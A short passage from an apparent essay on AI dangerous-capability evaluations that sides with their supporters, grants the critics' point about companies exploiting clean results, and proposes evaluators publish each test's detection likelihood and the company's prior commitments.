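The supporters have the better argument about whether to develop evaluations, because even a ban on dangerous abilities would need a way to detect them. The SAT dispute also suggests that evidence can lead an organisation to change what it tells the public without a new law. But the critics are right about how companies can use a clean result. An evaluator could make this harder by publishing, with every result, how likely the test was to detect the ability and what the company had agreed to do if the test detected it. If the company had agreed to nothing, the evaluator should disclose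 that.
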